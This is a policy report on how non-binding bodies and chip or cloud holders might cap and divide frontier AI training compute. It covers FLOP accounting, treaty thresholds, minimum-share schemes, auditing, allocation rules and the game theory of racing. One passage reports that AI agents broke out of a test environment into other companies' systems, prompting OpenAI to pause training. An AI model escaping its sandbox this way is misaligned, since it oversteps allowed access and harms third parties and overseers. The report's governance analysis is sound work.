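# Limiting and Sharing Out AI Training Compute Without Legal Authority: Advisory Bodies and Control of Chips and Cloud Capacity

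## Training compute, who controls it, and the problem of limiting it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer performs to train an AI model. Training means running data through the model repeatedly and adjusting its internal numbers. This takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe training as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. The amount a model needs depends on its size and design, the volume of data, and how often the developer reuses that data.

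Few companies can pay for training on the largest scale. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. During 2026, people at several of them began to call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models without stopping it. Limiting compute is an obvious way to do this, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on inputs such as compute as the most representative case for pacing so far. An aggregate limit would cap the total compute that a group of developers may use for a stated purpose in a stated period.

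As far as the public record shows, nobody had set such a limit by December 2026. A non-binding body is a council, forum or committee whose decisions no member is legally obliged to follow. The question here is whether such a body could set a limit and divide it among developers, and whether whoever holds the chips could enforce it without legal authority. The evidence has to come from theory, precedent, proposals and partial cases.

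### Counting the operations

The total for a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

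100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A developer can reach the same amount of training compute in different ways. Using half the chips for twice as long gives the same total. Better software that raises utilisation from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter without any new chips. So an outsider who knows only the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran can calculate the most compute the developer could have used (here about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at full utilisation). To work out how much was actually used, the outsider must learn the utilisation from the developer.

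Even stating a chip's rated speed requires a convention about number length, because many chips run faster on shorter numbers. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates who holds the world's AI chips. It converts every chip into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, or on 16-bit numbers for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. On this scale, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The scale measures capacity, whereas training compute is the amount of computation actually done. A body that wrote its limit in FLOP would first have to specify how to count operations on numbers of different lengths, or developers would choose the method that favoured them.

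A model's capability also depends on the algorithms used to train it, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency doubles, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP does what 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP did in the base year. A ceiling fixed in plain FLOP thus allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve.

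Finally, the same chips can switch between training models and running them for customers, so anyone who sets a limit must say which uses count. The usual distinction is between capabilities compute, which covers experiments, data generation, training and everything else that makes models more capable, and external inference, which is running finished models for outside customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of that went to serving customers, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Spending only roughly tracks the number of operations performed. In its prospectus, the company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it does not disclose how it decides the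 split.

### From the lithography machine to the developer

Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them a better means of control: large clusters can be detected, an owner can exclude users from them, their computing power can be measured, and the supply chain behind them is extremely concentrated.

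That chain starts with lithography. The Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Fabrication comes next, where TSMC of Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips. The chip designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China. Sastry and colleagues say that a small number of actors dominate all three stages, and they call the chain highly inelastic, meaning that output cannot rise quickly when demand does.

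Buyers further down the supply chain are nearly as few. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's methodology. Epoch AI estimates that five very large technology companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google held the most because of the TPU chips it designs for itself. It puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. These figures rest on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and they predate construction in 2026.

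Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. The table follows Epoch AI's account for all five developers. The information on Anthropic's later suppliers comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report in *Fortune*.

| Developer | Whose chips it uses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents nearly all, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave |
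| Anthropic | Rents nearly all, mainly from Amazon and Google; in 2026 also from Microsoft and SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Presumably mostly its parent company's |
| Meta | Presumably mostly its parent company's, plus some from Google and CoreWeave |
| xAI | Owned most of its own until SpaceX bought the company |

Anthropic's prospectus shows what renting compute involves. Reuters saw a confidential version in September 2026. According to its report, published by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, the company plans to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade and must pay about 80% of that whatever happens. Neither side can cancel the equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom unless there is a default, while the agreements with xAI are largely cancellable at 90 days' notice. In the prospectus, Anthropic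 warns investors that a supplier could curtail, reprice or terminate its compute, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its suppliers and investors. The company has started to lease chips directly and place them in dedicated data centres, so the line between renters and owners may shift in the next few years.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half. An agreement among those five to limit training compute would therefore probably have left more than half of the world's capacity uncovered. Some of that capacity was for rent, though a newcomer could not easily gather enough of it in one place to train a frontier model.

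### Limits, shares and orders

Discussion of "capping compute" often conflates limiting the total, dividing the total among developers, and giving an order to a particular company. Suppose a council of experts announces that four developers should together use no more than 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for training next year, enough for four runs of the size calculated above. This is an aggregate limit, which doesn't specify how much each developer may use, so each has a reason to train early, before the others use up the total.

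If the council adds that each developer should take a quarter, or that the largest should take 40%, it has assigned shares. A council can assign shares without setting a limit. For example, a rule that gives each of four developers a quarter of whatever chips come to market doesn't limit any developer's total, because the supply may double.

An order tells a particular developer what to do, such as not to start a training run in March. It can halt that run while total training compute grows elsewhere. A statute would normally combine a limit, shares and orders by having a regulator set the cap, issue permits and prosecute whoever exceeds them, which is perhaps why people seldom separate the three. A non-binding body can announce a limit and propose shares, but it can only advise a company to stop, not order it to.

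### Holding chips and having authority over their users

A resource holder is the government or company that controls the supply of chips or cloud capacity. Some holders also have legal power over the users, but many do not.

A government that owns a national supercomputer has both the computing resource and legal authority. It can deny a developer use of the machine, and it can pass a law about what that developer does on other machines. Google, as a supplier to Anthropic, has the resource without the authority. It has obligations under a contract until the contract runs out. It may then refuse to sell more, or may sell only to customers that keep to stated terms, an arrangement called conditional supply. Google has no say over what Anthropic does with chips rented from Amazon.

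The United States government, by contrast, has legal authority over exports of Nvidia's chips to China but does not own the chips. Nvidia and AMD designed special versions for the Chinese market to comply with its export controls. Some proposers have neither chips nor authority. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that companies move compute away from capabilities research, but no company is obliged to do so. A non-binding council is in the same position unless someone who controls chips or cloud capacity decides to act on its advice.

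### Developers that would slow down together

The best evidence that developers might want such advice is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter published in July that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need the option to buy time. It adds that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone loses ground.

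The letter is evidence of a wish to coordinate and of why coordination has not happened by itself. It does not ask anyone to slow down now or mention compute.

More than 1,200 employees signed the open letter within days. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) uses a copy of the list from 28 July, which had 1,134 signatories, and counts 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a tally based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which signatories make up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure counts every signatory from Google as DeepMind staff. These are small minorities, but the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and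 both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Thezvi points out that xAI was conspicuously missing. That is a serious gap for a limit that depends on everybody joining, especially because xAI's owner also rents chips to Anthropic.

The heads of the two companies later said similar things in their own names. OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic's prospectus supports pacing less strongly. As thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but considers any further pacing useless unless the whole industry takes part, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

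Developers do sometimes slow down on their own. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had to pause its own model training in the summer after its agents broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that at the end of November Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, without an incident forcing it to. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. But no developer has offered to hold back for as long as the risks might require while its competitors carry on.

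Not everyone who signed believed that pacing would work. Danny Sawyer of Google called it extremely difficult and thought it could do more harm than good without proper care; he signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, objected that many slowdown proposals put control of AI into a few hands, which could happen if the owners of the chips enforced a limit. Dawn Song of Meta supported building the tools but warned against arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture the true risk. A ceiling on training compute, measured in FLOP, is such a threshold unless someone can show how the number relates to danger.

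The signatories also disagreed about whether to wait for the law. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too consequential for voluntary commitments alone and asked for binding oversight. By late November Amodei agreed with her at least about compliance, writing that only a law could make it widespread. If he is right, a recommended limit needs some other backing, most likely from the small group of companies that own the chips. Google, Meta and SpaceX are in that group, and each also develops the models that the limit would restrict.

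## Setting a total and dividing it: caps, minimum shares and compute accounts

A council that wanted to limit training compute would first have to choose what to count. It could count the operations in each training run, the operations a developer spends on capabilities work in a year, the chips a developer holds, or the percentage of those chips used for work other than improving models. Researchers have proposed all of these, mostly for a government to enforce, but not all of them set a total that could be divided.

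A ceiling on single training runs does not limit a developer's total compute. If no developer may use more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one model, a developer with enough chips can still train ten models of that size in a year. A ceiling on capabilities compute gives each developer a budget for a period, and the budgets add up to an aggregate limit. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, suggests that such a budget could reset at regular intervals, or whenever an audit confirmed that the developer had not used it for prohibited work. The developer would decide how to divide its budget among experiments, data generation and training.

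A ceiling on hardware limits the yearly total indirectly, because a chip can perform only so many operations per second. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, and a quarter more at 50%. This kind of ceiling is the simplest to check, because outsiders can count chips more easily than operations. It is also the least targeted, because it restricts serving customers as much as training.

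A minimum percentage for one use of compute limits what is left for other uses. If a company must devote at least 70% of its compute to customers, it has at most 30% left for everything else. But that 30% amounts to more compute as the company's total grows, so this kind of rule doesn't set a fixed total either.

### A ceiling on each training run

The idea of a treaty on compute is a few years old. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, at a time when few people had tried to write one. Two years later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence until developers can do it safely, published a full text with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature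 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| From 10²² FLOP up to the ban | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

A developer in the monitored band would have to report the run in advance, give inspectors supervised access to all its code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The threshold for existing models is lower because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Nobody can recall the many that are freely downloadable, but states could still stop people from improving them much.

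The draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its count by switching to numbers with fewer bits. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons each, as a precedent for a numerical cap.

The thresholds are very low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 90-day run in the earlier example would exceed the ban's threshold 300 times over. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use the number of operations as a proxy. Nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model needs either, so the drafters set the ceiling below the level they expect to be dangerous. They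 describe their numbers as guesses that need further study, and so partly concede Dawn Song's objection to arbitrary thresholds.

To support the ceiling, any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer hiding a cluster of that size could do only limited training on it.

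An advisory council could copy the agreement's procedure for changing its thresholds. A technical body proposes changes, and its director can make urgent ones immediately, but these lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approves them. The executive council's initial members are the United States and China, and each member has a veto. Little else in the agreement would work without legal authority, because states would have to prohibit the runs, inspect the sites and impose sanctions. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission of chips for monitoring because some owners would refuse and those who agreed would not trust each other.

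Ceilings on training runs can also be less effective for reasoning models, which spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer. OpenAI released one in late 2024. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an ordinary model of similar scale would have needed ten times the training compute to match models of this type on certain science and mathematics tests. The gain may be smaller on other tasks. Where it holds, a developer could train a reasoning model just below the ceiling and match the performance of an ordinary model trained well above it.

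### Minimum shares for other uses

In August 2026, shortly after the employees' open letter, AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a different scheme. *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that each frontier developer spend a minimum share of its compute on external inference and another on safety research that it publishes. The paper gives 70% and 25% as example minimums, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities work.

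The 70% is meant to let companies keep earning money. At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, so the company would have to increase that share at least 2.6 times to reach 70%. It could probably find enough customers. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported in October 2026 that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. But if every developer moved capacity to customers at the same time, prices would presumably fall.

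The 25% comes with a publication rule because the group doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research. Most projects mix the two, and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. Auditors would therefore mainly check that the company had published its code and results. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

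If researchers must publish everything, they may avoid experimenting on the company's most advanced code, which would make their safety work less relevant to its most capable models. AI Futures Project would start with a minimum share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It would let auditors approve exceptions, and would raise the minimum only once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. In its modelling, the group assumes that the published research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

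Inference can also feed back into training. A company could train on its customers' conversations, or have an outside firm generate data with its models and send the results back. The group wants companies to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. Even a complete pause, which the group describes as a 100% minimum for external inference, would have gaps, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers could keep making inference cheaper.

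The group's most serious doubt is that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time too early, when AI systems are less capable. It thinks slowing down matters most once AI systems are doing much of the research, because the risk of going too fast is then highest and the available systems are most useful for safety work. One alternative it considers is to let companies use a model in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, which would slow progress more at the later stage.

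In principle the group prefers a ceiling on risk, with independent assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. This would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. But it would depend on the assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could use against a company it disliked. Compute percentages are cruder, but they apply to everyone equally and violations are easier to prove, which is a considerable advantage for a council that can rely only on its credibility.

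The group worked out these ideas in about a week. Its members disagree about whether to start pacing aggressively now or wait until AI can fully automate software engineering, but they agree on trying a moderate version immediately. They assume the US government enforces the rules, though they think coordination between companies might be enough for some of the rules.

If the aim is to limit total compute, the percentages need an absolute cap as well. At 5%, a developer whose fleet can perform 10²⁸ operations a year may use 5 × 10²⁶ of them on capabilities. If it doubles the fleet, it may use 10²⁷. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also wants to redirect compute, but only when a specified kind of automated AI research passes a risk threshold. Until then, developers could keep expanding their fleets and training on them.

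### Keeping the accounts

Whichever limit a council chose, it would need to know how developers use their compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that any counting standard should be practical and hard to game, and should not discourage responsible risk management. If the hours a company spends testing a model for dangerous abilities count against its limit, it has a reason to test less.

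Larsen and Dean set out a detailed method in November 2026 that begins with the company logging every job that runs on its chips. For each job, it records the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code and datasets, and which other jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, it records the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text later goes into training. It also keeps transcripts, except for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain.

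Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and classifies the jobs, partly by hand and partly with AI. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define this category precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot gain much capability from work outside it. The company also estimates how much of its capacity stood idle.

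The company then publishes the result in a report, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor verifies it. The report includes the percentages, the method, the conversion ratios between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work, so that outsiders can judge whether it classified them correctly.

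In the example account without pacing, capabilities work takes 66% of compute, made up of 64% for research and development and 2% for customer inference that the company later trains on. Serving customers takes 19%, classifiers that check for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. With pacing, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. AI Futures Project would cut capabilities work much further, to 5%. If the company's fleet grew 3.3-fold, 20% of it would provide as much compute as the original 66%.

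The accounts are in chip-hours, but most of the caps in this section are in FLOP. Better utilisation gets more operations out of the same hours without changing the published percentages, so a council with a FLOP limit would also have to ask for total hours and utilisation.

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method could withstand a real slowdown, when companies would have much more to gain from cheating. A company might misclassify capabilities work, or have work done on outside compute that its accounts don't cover. Neither requires an outright lie, since staff under pressure can decide many borderline cases in the company's favor. They recommend that companies state explicitly that they do neither of these things. Cloud operators' own meter readings could be a further check. Larsen and Dean claim that additional safeguards could reduce the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

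How good that is depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means 6% of capabilities compute, a company reporting 20% might really be using a little over 21%. If it means 6% of all compute, the true figure could be 26%, nearly a third more than reported. That error would be larger than a 5% allowance. Compute accounts may therefore not be accurate enough to verify very tight limits, at least until someone has tested the method on a real company.

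The method does help a body without legal powers. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures first in their safety frameworks under California's SB 53, and later in a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. A company could then exceed a recommended limit without breaking any law, but it would take a legal risk if it lied about doing so.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

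Suppose a council caps a developer's training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP a year and never changes the number. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient every year, effective compute after *t* years is

effective compute = 10²⁷ × *g*ᵗ

The same cap allows effective compute of 9 × 10²⁷ after two years if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 3.6 × 10²⁸ if it grows sixfold. To hold effective compute steady, the council would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in the first case and 2.8 × 10²⁵ in the second. A council that misjudged the growth rate could therefore set the cap four times too high or too low within two years. AI Futures Project proposes measuring models' capabilities directly and adjusting the compute shares accordingly, which would avoid having to estimate *g*.

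Scher and colleagues use a historical average of threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency a year. At that rate, a single H100 could do after three years what 16 can do today, and a rule that exempts clusters of 16 would exempt a great deal of training. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. The draft agreement would therefore prohibit some research on algorithms and allow monitored runs to use only approved techniques. No advisory body could impose those restrictions, and the drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

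ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. Cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 20% divides capabilities compute by 3.3. If efficiency tripled in a year, that would make up for most of the cut, provided the cut did not slow the research.

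A compute cap might slow AI innovation, because researchers need compute for their experiments. To find out how much they need, Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, listed 36 innovations that went into two openly documented families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with their predecessors. He used the original paper for each innovation to estimate how many operations the experiments had taken and how fast the researchers' hardware was. He then examined how many of the innovations would have been possible under a given cap.

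Even a cap as strict as the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100s. The transformer paper used one machine with eight much older chips. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware, at least briefly. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A tight cap on hardware might have stopped that work even though a cap on operations would have allowed it.

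The most compute-intensive project in the catalogue used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow about 2,600 projects of that size. A developer with a fixed compute budget could therefore cut back its largest training runs and keep improving its algorithms with little disruption.

The exact numbers may be wrong, because published papers leave out many failed experiments and the catalogue covers neither closed models nor the later stages of training. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, so the cap's real effect might be even smaller than estimated. More importantly, experiments are growing. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and that caps near that level might then slow progress. Such caps would still be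 a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025. He concludes that governments would probably have to combine caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give more reason to think that a cap would work. They study the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both task length and the compute used to develop the models grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so the two growth rates are proportional, and halving the growth rate of compute halves that of task length. A cap would then slow both algorithms and training. But the model rules out by assumption the case in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without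 more hardware, which is close to what the signatories of the open letter fear.

The two findings are compatible. In the first years of a cap, developers could rely on experiments that need little compute. If experiments kept needing more compute, a fixed budget would restrict them more every year.

### Dividing the total among developers

Dividing compute causes friction even inside a company, where managers have the authority to decide. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, according to the Hindustan Times, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. A council would divide compute among rivals who could refuse to accept the result.

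Suppose it has the 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the earlier example to divide among three invented developers. That is 120 units of 10²⁵ FLOP each. Last year Alder, a large established company, used 105 units, Birch used 60 and Cedar, a newcomer, used 15, for a total of 180. Alder and Birch have no spare chips, but Cedar has enough for 30 units. Birch expects to profit most from training and would pay up to $30 million for permission to use one unit. Alder would pay up to $20 million and Cedar up to $10 million.

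| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 70 | 40 | 10 | None |
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 (can use 30) | None |
| Auction | 60 | 60 | 0 | Alder and Birch pay the auctioneer $1.2 billion each |
| Equal shares, then trade | 60 | 60 | 0 | Alder and Birch pay Cedar $400 million each |
| Past use, then trade | 60 | 60 | 0 | Birch pays Alder and Cedar $200 million each |

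Dividing by past use cuts every developer by a third and favours Alder. It also rewards whoever trained most before the council chose its base year, so discussing the rule could make developers rush to train more. The rule distorts the accounts too, because a developer gains by classifying as much work as possible as capabilities compute during the base year and as little as possible afterwards.

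Equal shares favour Cedar, which gets more than it can use. Ten units go unused unless Cedar buys chips or the council lets it sell the units. Alder loses more than 60% of last year's compute and would be the first to leave. The council would also have to decide who counts as a developer, since a company could double its share by splitting in two.

In the auction, Birch outbids the others for the 60 units it can use, Alder wins the remaining 60, and Cedar gets nothing. Birch and Alder both pay $20 million a unit, the highest losing bid. An auction favours developers that have money and expect large profits, and these may not be the careful ones. An advisory council could collect the $2.4 billion only if the developers had signed a contract to pay it.

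Tradable permits lead to the same final use of compute as the auction, however the council first hands them out. The starting allocation changes who gets the money. Cedar receives $800 million if it starts with an equal share and $200 million if it starts with its past share, so the developers would argue just as hard over that allocation. In both cases the newcomer sells all its permits and only two companies are left training, which would support Luke Drago's worry about control in a few hands.

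Minimum percentages also divide compute, without anyone having to announce the shares, because each developer keeps the same fraction of its own fleet. If the three fleets were proportional to the units each company can use, Alder would get 54% of the capabilities compute, Birch 31% and Cedar 15%. This favours whoever owns or rents the most chips, and a developer can increase its share by getting more chips.

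Trading depends most heavily on compliance. Birch would pay $400 million for 20 extra units only if it expected to lose something by using them without a permit.

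## Why developers might follow a recommendation that nobody can enforce

An advisory council could not fine Birch for training without a permit, but its advice could still change what Birch does. Birch's best choice depends on what it expects Alder and Cedar to do, and a recommendation can change those expectations. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps show when a change in expectations is enough to change Birch's choice.

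### What advice can change

A recommendation can single out one of many possible agreements. All three developers might prefer any division of the total to an unlimited race, but Alder wants shares based on past use and Cedar wants equal ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on rivalry between states, gives an everyday example of this problem. Two friends have different favourite coffee shops, but each would rather be with the other than alone at their favourite. They need some reason to settle on one shop.

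The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), used the term focal point for an option that people expect each other to choose. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had made no arrangements. Most chose Grand Central station, and nearly all chose noon. A published limit of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP could work in the same way, even if it isn't the best possible number, as long as each developer expects the others to settle on it.

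Advice can also define what counts as a breach. If developers agree only to "slow down", a company that trains for longer on fewer chips may believe it is complying while its rivals think it is cheating. With a written compute ceiling and rules about which operations count toward it, all the developers know in advance what would break the agreement.

Public advice can make intentions common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Without common knowledge, a developer willing to hold back if its rivals did may still race because it doubts them, or because it thinks they doubt it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei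 agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A council could collect conditional offers like these and publish them once every developer had made one. But a developer loses nothing by making such an offer, and one that meant to carry on would also like its rivals to pause, so it might well make the same offer.

Finally, a council can pool information that developers keep private. Each company knows much more about its own models' failures than about its rivals'. If the combined evidence makes disaster look more likely, a developer may no longer want to race.

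### Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a developer that is certain all its rivals will hold back will hold back too. Advice alone can settle this kind of game by giving each developer enough confidence in the others. It cannot settle a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer would gain by racing even if it were certain that all its rivals would hold back.

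*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model to show that the same race can be either. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. A side that builds it loses control of it with probability *q*, and both sides then suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. If it keeps control, it gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Racing against a rival that holds back is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which falls below 0 when

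*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at a 10% chance of disaster. If it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is at 1%. The table gives one side's expected payoffs for *W* = 1 and *D* = 9.

| What the two sides do | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 0.5 | −1.0 |
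| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It holds back, its rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the chance of disaster is 5%, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. At 20%, racing is worse than holding back if the rival holds back, but still better if the rival races. So each side should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least (1 − *q*)*W* / *qD*, which is 44% when the chance of disaster is 20% and 81% when it is 12%. A council would have to make each developer almost certain of the others if the chance of disaster were just above the crossover, but moderate trust would be enough if it were well above.

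Pooling information could also help by moving developers past the crossover. Suppose two developers both put the chance of disaster at 5%, and each then privately sees a warning sign that is twice as likely to appear if disaster is coming. Each raises its estimate to 9.5%, just below the crossover, and races. If they shared what they had seen, and the two signs were independent, their estimate would rise to about 17%, and each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. But this requires honest reporting, and a developer that wanted its rivals to slow down would have a reason to exaggerate.

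It is unclear which of the two games developers are playing. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of AI disaster at 10% or more, which would be enough for an assurance game if they thought disaster was at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But one commenter replied that winning might be as good as disaster would be bad, especially to a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. The chance of disaster would then have to reach 50% before the race became an assurance game. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, other researchers call the race between states a trust dilemma, because racing makes war and loss of control more likely. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the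 adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If this classification is right, advice might be enough to get developers to adopt common safety tests, but not to limit their training compute.

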